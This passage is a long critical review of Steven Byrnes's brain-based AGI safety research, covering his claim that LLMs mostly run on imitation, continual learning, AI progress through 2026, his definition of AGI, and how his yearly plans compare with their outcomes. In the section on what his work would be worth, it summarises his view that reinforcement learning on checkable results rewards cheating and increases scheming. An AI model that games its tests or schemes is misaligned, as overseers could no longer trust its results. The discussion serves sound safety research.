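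Pretraining multiplies the chance of finding the proof by 10⁴⁷ (about 156 doublings), and the later stages multiply it by 300 (about 8 doublings). Pretraining therefore accounts for about 95 percent of the doublings. Byrnes adds that the later stages seem to change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) much less than pretraining does. He concludes that they mostly favour some of the model's existing patterns of behaviour over others, and don't create new ones from scratch.

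This is a reasonable way to describe where an LLM's abilities come from, but it doesn't show where they will stop. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and the pretrained model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate at each step to 99 percent, that chance becomes 37 percent, even though the rate at each step has risen by only half a doubling and every step may still look like something a person would do.

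Byrnes acknowledged in 2025 that his rule of thumb might stop being true if developers scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) far enough. He still believed it a year later, and in July 2026 he published a post titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

### Why imitating a learner may not be enough

The argument most directly relevant to a ceiling concerns continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems don't have it built in. If a user explains something to a language model in one conversation, the model itself won't retain it in the next. According to the essay, humans are still better at this.

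In March 2026, Byrnes argued that an LLM can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. When a person learns a new subject, the connections in their brain change over weeks or months, but an LLM's weights stay fixed after training. To imitate a learner, the model would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the learner's weights using only its temporary activity. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator on an imaginary hypercomputer could do this, but he doesn't think a real one can.

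He often explains this with a thought experiment. An LLM is trained on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. It is then given a pile of linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can consult while working. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that the books don't already answer and develop the ideas further. Linear algebra's concepts build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices.

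A human student would learn the stack of concepts gradually and remember each one. The LLM reads everything "with fresh eyes" each time it produces a word, and has only a fixed number of processing layers in which to make sense of it. Byrnes says the LLM's notes to itself don't help, because they are just more text that it doesn't understand.

A reader who works through this argument in detail in the post's comments thinks Byrnes underrates the notes a model can write for itself. Information can't move from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones while it produces a single word, but it can once the model writes the word and reads it back. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 words goes through 100,000 layers of processing in sequence, though it must reduce its result to one word after every 100. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that its own early layers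 can process quickly. The reader admits that current models are bad at this and that the method might be messy and inefficient, but points out that human progress in linear algebra was too. Another reader finds Byrnes's side convincing, because human learning involves so many successive changes that ten or so steps could hardly replace them.

The first reader also questioned whether AI needs to learn anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. AI research already has well-developed concepts, which LLMs have learned in training. If LLMs can automate that research without inventing many new concepts, the missing ability might not stop them.

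Developers could also keep changing the weights. One commenter pointed to February 2026 work by Sakana AI, in which one network reads a document and instantly produces an adjustment to another network's weights. Byrnes called the ideas cool but didn't think they were "real" continual learning in his sense. He said a different system that collected data and retrained itself in a loop might or might not work, but that his post wasn't about that.

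This leaves a large gap in the case for a stall. He may well be right that an imitative model with frozen weights can't learn like a person, but companies have no reason to keep the weights frozen if they can make money by updating them. Another reader, who had long shared his view of what a context window can't do, reported that relying on it had made their predictions about AI worse on the whole. They now lean towards betting that small modifications, such as retraining a model from time to time on its own reasoning, will be enough.

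When a reader asked whether Byrnes was writing only about pretrained models or also about models after reinforcement learning, he admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in jumping between the two. He thinks his argument about continual learning does not depend on how much reinforcement learning contributes.

### The record to December 2026

LLMs have not levelled off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with results over 18 months and finds that most people expected too little, including expert forecasters and AI researchers. Todd, who writes about AGI and took part in a forecasting panel, includes his own misses:

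| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

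In the third row, a task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more.

AI advanced fastest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

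These results weaken one of the observations Byrnes offered in support of his theory. In the discussion of his March post, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs, despite impressive achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He also said that LLMs do best on self-contained tasks, and a proof is one, so he can explain the Riemann hypothesis result after the fact. But mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years with the concepts they had. If a system that only recombines existing concepts can prove it, recombination can achieve much more than his theory suggested.

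AI is also speeding up the research that produces it. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) described capabilities as still improving exponentially, and possibly faster than that as developers began using AI to build AI. In November the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, listed the report as one of that week's three big stories. Two months earlier, under the headline "We're nowhere near the ceiling," Patel (2026) had interviewed three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

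Byrnes can point out that METR measured well-specified tasks, the kind he expects LLMs to be good at. Some of the economic record also supports him. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. Progress has also been slower than in the boldest scenarios. *AI 2027* described AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent.

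How far all this should move someone depends on when they thought a stall would show. Suppose a person began with even odds that LLMs would stall before AGI. They thought that if a stall was coming, there was a 60 percent chance of seeing no sign of it by the end of 2026, and that if it wasn't coming, the chance was 95 percent. Their probability of a stall should now be

0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

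These numbers are only an illustration, since the right update depends on when someone expected the stall. It should be much larger for someone who expected a stall to be visible by now, and close to zero for someone who expected it only at the very end. Byrnes has given no date for the stall, so nobody can say how much he should update.

### What counts as AGI

Some people think LLMs have already reached AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen said so in April 2025 about OpenAI's o3, which later systems have far surpassed. LLMs don't meet Byrnes's definition, which he illustrates with an AI that builds a billion-dollar company without human help. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds the ability to invent language, science and technology from scratch. Claude needed neither ability to help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

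The forecasting panel LEAP also sets a high bar for AGI, as Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade AGI forecasts. AI has to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median date for this is 2050. By contrast, Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, which makes the prediction hard to grade.

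Byrnes's definition of AGI suits his purpose because he worries about an AI that could take over and run the world. Such an AI would have to manage long, open-ended projects without people. An AI could be excellent at mathematics and still need humans to keep the power on. So when he declines to call today's systems AGI, he isn't simply raising his standard as AI improves.

Critics can fairly complain that Byrnes's definition of AGI protects his forecast that LLMs will stall before reaching it. AI could prove every famous conjecture, write nearly all software and double the speed of AI research, and he could still say that LLMs hadn't reached AGI. Even if an AI built a billion-dollar company, he could say that it was no longer an LLM in his sense, because its developers would probably have used a great deal of reinforcement learning and some way of updating its weights after release. He gives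 no date for the stall and doesn't clearly define what counts as an LLM, so he could defend the forecast against almost any result.

Some of Byrnes's supporting claims, however, are much easier to test than his forecast. The best example is his definite prediction about the linear algebra experiment, which he says nobody has run. Removing every trace of linear algebra from the training data would be difficult and a full-sized training run would be expensive, but researchers could start with a smaller field that depends on several layers of new concepts. If a model with fixed weights learned the field from textbooks and then extended it, the March argument would be wrong.

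It would also count against Byrnes's view if an LLM introduced a concept that mathematicians adopted and built on, as they did with the matrix. His claim about imitation would be weakened if reinforcement learning regularly produced strategies that the pretrained model had practically no chance of finding, even one step at a time. And if an agent ran an ordinary business for a year or two, dealing with new staff, products and disputes without people rescuing it, that would be strong evidence against the forecast even if its revenue were far below a billion dollars. Byrnes could make these tests more useful by saying in advance which kinds of retraining he would still count as part of an LLM.

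### What his work would be worth if LLMs reach AGI

If LLMs reached AGI mostly by imitating people, Byrnes's main project would lose much of its value for safety. The models would learn human-like desires and habits from their training text, as he thinks current models do, so developers would have less need to write compassion into a reward function. The neuroscience would still be interesting, but he chose it because he thought AI safety would depend on it.

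He doubts that imitation could take LLMs that far. *Foom & Doom 2* describes how successive stages of training change their behaviour. Pretraining on human text produces niceness that is mostly sincere, some niceness that would turn to betrayal given the chance, and a good deal of incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Training on feedback removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour but can't separate the two kinds of niceness. Reinforcement learning on checkable results then selects for success by any means, so he expects it to increase the share of scheming. He compares this to an exchange rate at which developers trade trustworthiness for competence. They can improve the rate by fixing faulty tests that reward cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can ever gain competence without losing some trustworthiness.

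On this account, LLMs that became superintelligent would have gone through far more selection for competence and kept less of what they learned from human text. If so, his work on why reward functions lead to scheming would apply to them directly, and sooner than he expected. His call for more research on reward functions would also still be valid. The proposed brain circuit would be harder to apply to LLMs, because it learns to recognise other people's feelings from one's own bodily pleasure and displeasure, which LLMs lack. Developers might instead find and use the model's concepts of human emotions.

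LLMs might also stall and still bring brain-like AGI closer. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, considers what would follow if LLMs' ability to do conceptually new mathematics could grow without limit. They might then do conceptually new work in general, and could invent kinds of AI beyond deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs. Byrnes's question about what reward function to use would then become urgent very quickly.

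But the same LLMs could also work on the question. An AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably read everything published on the hypothalamus and propose many circuits much faster than Byrnes could. It couldn't supply measurements that nobody has made, and people would still have to tell its good proposals from the merely plausible ones. They would do this better if someone had already worked out what a good answer must explain, which is the part of Byrnes's work that depends least on his forecast.

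## Each year's plan set against the next year's report

Byrnes's later reviews link to the earlier ones, so readers can compare what he planned with what he did. He makes only part of this comparison himself. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he recalls that he had meant to apply his neuroscience to alignment and writes, "that's what I did," but he doesn't go through his other plans from the year before.

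The outcomes of his 2022 and 2024 plans come from his later reviews, and those of the newer plans from his posts of 2026:

| Plan | Stated | What Byrnes reported later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more time on theories of social instincts and on matching them to the anatomy | 2022 | One circuit that might explain several instincts | Done |
| Work out which experiments are needed and get someone to do them | 2022 | Academic groups were slowly measuring the relevant cells | Left to others |
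| Write a follow-up to *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* | 2022 | Nothing in 2024; in 2025 he gave up a larger piece that would have dealt with it | Dropped |
| Think more about training environments | 2022 | Still an open question in 2024 and 2025 | Carried forward |
| Start with the big picture of AGI safety | 2024 | Two long posts; he abandoned a third | Mostly done |
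| After that, probably return to social instincts | 2024 | Three posts, during what he called a neuroscience "hiatus" | Partly done |
| Turn blog posts into a paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring | 2024 | A 200-page preprint of the 2022 series; no word of a journal paper | Not mentioned |
| Work out what an AGI with human-like social instincts would do | 2025 | Long, unfinished notes in July 2026 | Partly done |
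| Work out how an AGI's desires could survive continual learning | 2025 | He corrected one of his conclusions and now leans towards letting values change | Partly done |
| Write pseudocode for reward functions and training environments | 2025 | Ideas in prose, far short of the detailed plan he wants | Not done by July 2026 |
| Compare the theory of social drives with research on personality | July 2026 | Not much progress by September | Begun |

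Byrnes carried out his most ambitious plan from 2022, although he had two years for it because he skipped a review. He also made progress on most of his other plans to think about something, even when he didn't finish. He did less well with plans that would have brought in other people's judgement.

Byrnes planned to turn to experiments if more than one theory survived, but he almost never has two, so he may never reach that step. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he treats experiments as something neuroscientists may eventually do, though he points to his post on laughter, where he suggests a way to investigate one of its open questions in the lab.

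The journal paper would have put his ideas in front of neuroscientists whose job was to look for faults. A reader of the 2024 review thought it was a great idea and said the paper would reach people who were prepared for it. The reader added that Byrnes could leave out the AI safety motivation because the ideas would stand on their own as a theory of cognition. The 200-page preprint only reissues the introductory series, so it isn't that paper. The 2026 preprint of his November 2024 post is closer to what he had planned, but preprint servers don't send papers to peer reviewers.

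Byrnes had hoped to use a follow-up to his post on defending the world against hostile AGIs to explain how readers' comments and letters had changed his mind. Three years later he still hadn't decided whether to change anything in the original post, a question he wrote that he had "gone back and forth on many times". By then he expected a single AI to dominate, which made the balance between attack and defence seem less important.

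Byrnes had understandable reasons for not carrying out these plans, since he has no laboratory and finds outreach stressful. He did continue some outreach, as he had promised, but podcast interviews are poorly suited to checking claims about the hypothalamus.

Byrnes raised the question of training environments in three reviews. In 2022, he asked whether an AGI that grew up in virtual reality would think the virtual world was the real one, and what developers could do about it. Raising an AGI in a robot body might avoid this, but he couldn't see how that would be practical or competitive. On a third option, he wrote, "Beats me." In 2024 he again asked what the training environment should be, and in 2025 he listed pseudocode for one as part of a solution. It's normal for a hard question to stay open that long, but he never noted in a review that he had carried it over, so a reader would have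 to compare all three to notice.

Byrnes's main plan for 2026 was to make progress either towards solving the alignment problem or towards proving that it has no solution. It would be hard to fail at this, because a good argument for either optimism or pessimism counts as progress. His two "immediate next steps", on social instincts and continual learning, were much more specific, and the July 2026 notes show that he worked on both.

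### How Byrnes grades his own work

Byrnes assesses his work in words and never gives odds that his research will succeed or a date by which it should. The only deadline among the plans in his 2024 and 2025 reviews is spring 2025 for the journal paper, and he said he would "probably" do it. He describes humanity's chances of surviving superintelligence only through his comparison with a film plot.

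Byrnes mostly measures his own confusion. In the 2025 review, he is proudest of his "deconfusion" about reward functions. He says he is confused about fewer things than a year earlier, but still "quite confused" about continual learning. This is a sensible way for a researcher to decide what to work on next, but readers can't use it to check his progress, because people also feel less confused when they become attached to a wrong idea. Byrnes allows for this to some extent, describing the private list he kept that year as things he thought he knew that he hadn't known in 2024.

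Byrnes is open about mistakes. Every post in the introductory series has a log of changes at the bottom. In the 2024 review he calls his first attempt to explain social status "flawed", and a year later he reports an important correction to the post that replaced it. He presents his 2025 writing about when to stop correcting an AGI's desires as one of that year's results, but says he isn't sure he stands by all of it.

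Byrnes also ranks his three 2025 posts on social instincts by importance, starting with one on what triggers sexual attraction and ending with *Social drives 2*. He reports abandoning the planned post on competing AGIs, having ended up with "a bunch of notes but much lingering confusion".

Byrnes names people who helped him find problems, including Seth Herd and Sharmake Farah, the sceptical reader who prompted two of his 2025 posts. He thanks Connor Leahy in particular for answering his post asking whether it was always inevitable that people wouldn't be able to understand the inner workings of advanced AI. The reviews for 2022, 2024 and 2025 invite readers to argue that he should spend his time differently, but he doesn't report that anyone has changed his plans this way.

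In *The Plan* (2022), a yearly update on his research, the alignment theorist John Wentworth recalls giving his approach a better than 50/50 chance of working before AGI kills everyone. He had privately estimated that it would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for putting them into practice, and a year later he thought seven remained. He also gave a 40 percent chance that within one or two years the alignment field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms by mid-2022 for finding "natural abstractions" (roughly, the high-level concepts that very different minds would all find useful) in simulated environments. He admitted that this "basically didn't happen", partly because he had spent so much time on conferences and training people. That target was easy to check, and the only comparable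 one in Byrnes's reviews is the journal paper. Wentworth's forecasts are less useful than they look, because the eight years came from his gut feeling about the rate of progress, and a single 40 percent forecast can be defended whether or not it comes true. Byrnes loses little by leaving out such forecasts, but he could set himself more targets that are easy to check.

### What other people have made of the work

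Byrnes's work has admirers, and some people use his ideas in their own writing. That doesn't show that his theory of social instincts is right, since people can admire and use an untested theory.

One reader of the 2024 review called it "brilliant work" and suggested that copying the brain's circuits for motivation might be the shortest route to alignment. The reader reasoned that neural network researchers in the 1980s tried to copy how the brain works, and their methods eventually produced today's most capable AIs, while approaches based on pure logic did worse.

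Adam Marblestone's Asterisk essay about Byrnes contains a reason to doubt this comparison. Marblestone recalls that brain-inspired ideas were popular in the early years of deep learning. But by around 2020 many AI researchers had accepted that simple, general methods with huge computing power do better than hand-crafted details, brain-inspired or not. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, draws little on the brain. The history of AI therefore suggests that borrowing a broad idea from the brain, such as learning in networks of simple units, can help. It gives less support to copying a particular circuit, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind for reward functions.

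Marblestone nevertheless agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the brain trains itself. He supports the division into Learning and Steering Subsystems with findings from several animals:

- **Mice.** In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn.
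- **Songbirds.** A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.
- **Fruit flies.** Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the brain's centre for learned associations. This suggests that even a small brain can train many predictors separately.

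The songbird evidence is the most useful of these for Byrnes's theory of social instincts. His circuit needs a reward that depends on learned content and a way for the brain to stop some of its learning in certain social situations. Birds seem to have both, but they use them for song, where the brain can compare a sound with a stored sound. This leaves open how a human brain recognises that a friend is unhappy. The mouse result fits the two-part division well, but a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do.

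Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and says that neither the anatomy nor the algorithms are fully worked out. He thinks trying to test the details without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". A serious attempt would take some very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years. He adds that if LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

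Marblestone is also not an independent referee. Byrnes thanks him in the 2025 review as one of his collaborators and test-readers. Marblestone had argued in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals, so he was likely to find a theory built on such signals attractive. That doesn't make his praise insincere, and he knows the subject well, but praise from a neuroscientist who had expected Byrnes to be wrong would be stronger evidence.

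Most of the other attention comes from people who write about AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in a series of yearly surveys of the field. Its compilers say they specialize in almost none of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. The 2024 survey links to Byrnes's review of that year. Such a link helps newcomers find the project, but two hours isn't enough to check a theory of the hypothalamus. Of the three posts the forum lists as linking to the 2024 review, one is the survey and Byrnes wrote the other two.

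The forum's audio feed, LessWrong (Curated & Popular), includes a narration of the 2025 review. The feed carries posts chosen by the forum's editors and any post with at least 125 points from readers' votes, so the review met at least one of these conditions. The 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research* had 59 points and one comment soon after it appeared. Points measure how many people liked a post, and people who follow Byrnes's work are more likely to read his yearly review.

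Byrnes cites no experiment that anyone designed to test his circuit, and the rat studies he mentions came before his theory.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by arguing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Byrnes is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, since alien motives are one of his objections to Plan Type 1. If Carlsmith is right, such motives needn't be dangerous, and developers would have less reason to pursue Byrnes's project of imitating human instincts. Byrnes's worry about continual learning would remain, however, because developers can't be sure in advance which inputs will matter.

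Others disagree with Byrnes about what AGI will look like. One alignment researcher thinks developers will most likely turn LLMs into dangerously capable agents by adding continuous learning and better control over their own thinking, though he allows that something like Byrnes's scenario could come first. A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, asked why Byrnes locates the crucial difference between people and LLMs in the cortex. The reader would have expected the difference to come from the structures below it, because LLMs have no equivalent of them. If so, AGI might be an LLM with some extra parts attached. The question is awkward for Byrnes because he attributes all human wants to structures below the cortex, but he can answer that the cortex explains how people understand so much.

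### Whether a lone theorist can report failure

Byrnes chooses his own problem, decides what would count as an answer, and judges the result himself. Someone in that position could report progress every year whatever happened. He said of 2025 that he was still in the mud but in a noticeably different part of it, which could describe almost any year of honest work.

The reviews also contain evidence against this suspicion, because they include admissions that someone who mainly wanted to look successful would have left out. Byrnes admitted in 2022 that he had no answer to his main question, and in 2025 that he had no good plan for alignment. He also gave up his spatial attention hypothesis five months after publishing it.

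Byrnes is honest about what he hasn't solved, but he can still overrate what he thinks he has solved, because he can correct only the mistakes that he or somebody else notices. The corrections he describes mostly came from rethinking a problem or from a reader's argument. These methods work well for finding contradictions and everyday counterexamples, but much less well for finding that a consistent, plausible theory is false, which measurements would be more likely to expose.

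In *The Plan*, Wentworth warns that when theory goes faster than expected and practice goes slower, the theory may be losing touch with reality. He thought the difference in his own case was too small to worry about. The warning applies to Byrnes, who found his year of theory far easier than his year of trying to apply it. Byrnes gives good reasons why alignment is harder than neuroscience, and that could explain the contrast even if his neuroscience is right. But a wrong theory would also be hard to apply, and his experience of the two years doesn't show which explanation is correct.

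A reader of the 2024 review asked about the biologist Michael Levin's work on agency in living tissue, and whether ideas like it could be extended to groups. Byrnes answered that he hadn't found the work relevant or useful. For questions about groups, he prefers a large collection of ordinary concepts, such as incentives, bureaucracy and miscommunication, to any grand framework. He added that perhaps he just didn't know what he was missing. The suggestion may well have been a distraction, but Byrnes works alone, so he had no colleague who might have spent a week checking.

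It is partly true that early conceptual work like Byrnes's has no better measure than the judgement of the person doing it. The final test would be a brain-like AGI that turned out to care about people, and waiting for that test would defeat the purpose of the work. Simple substitutes can also do harm. Counting papers, for example, would give Byrnes a reason to write up safe ideas and avoid hard ones.

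But he hasn't made much use of some easier tests. For example, he could publish his private list of things he thinks he has learned and review it a year later. If he withdrew six of 20 items, readers would know roughly how far to trust the next list. Someone else would need to choose which items he re-examines, because he won't withdraw conclusions he never revisits.

Another test would apply Byrnes's own standard that an answer should be legible pseudocode. Two people who know some neuroscience but have never discussed the theory with him could read his account of the circuit and write down what it predicts in ten unfamiliar social situations. If they disagreed with each other or with him, the account would rely too much on his intuition. This test would directly address the complaint that he adds new mechanisms when a reader raises a hard case.

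He could also compare his theory with a rival, *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on innate drives by the anonymous psychology blog Slime Mold Time Mold. Byrnes spent a day or two writing a response to it. He was glad that somebody was studying the subject but thought the series got many of the details wrong. Rivals are rare in this area, so it would be worth finding a case where the two theories predict different behaviour.

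Byrnes thinks a reward for friends' happiness also produces a wish for approval. Programmers could test this in a small simulation without finding any cells, because the claim is about what a learning system will come to want. They could give simple agents this reward, put them together in a simulated world, and vary how often the reward arrives during eye contact. If the agents learned to help each other but never tried to win approval, Byrnes would have to explain what the simulation lacked or add the mechanism he thought unnecessary.
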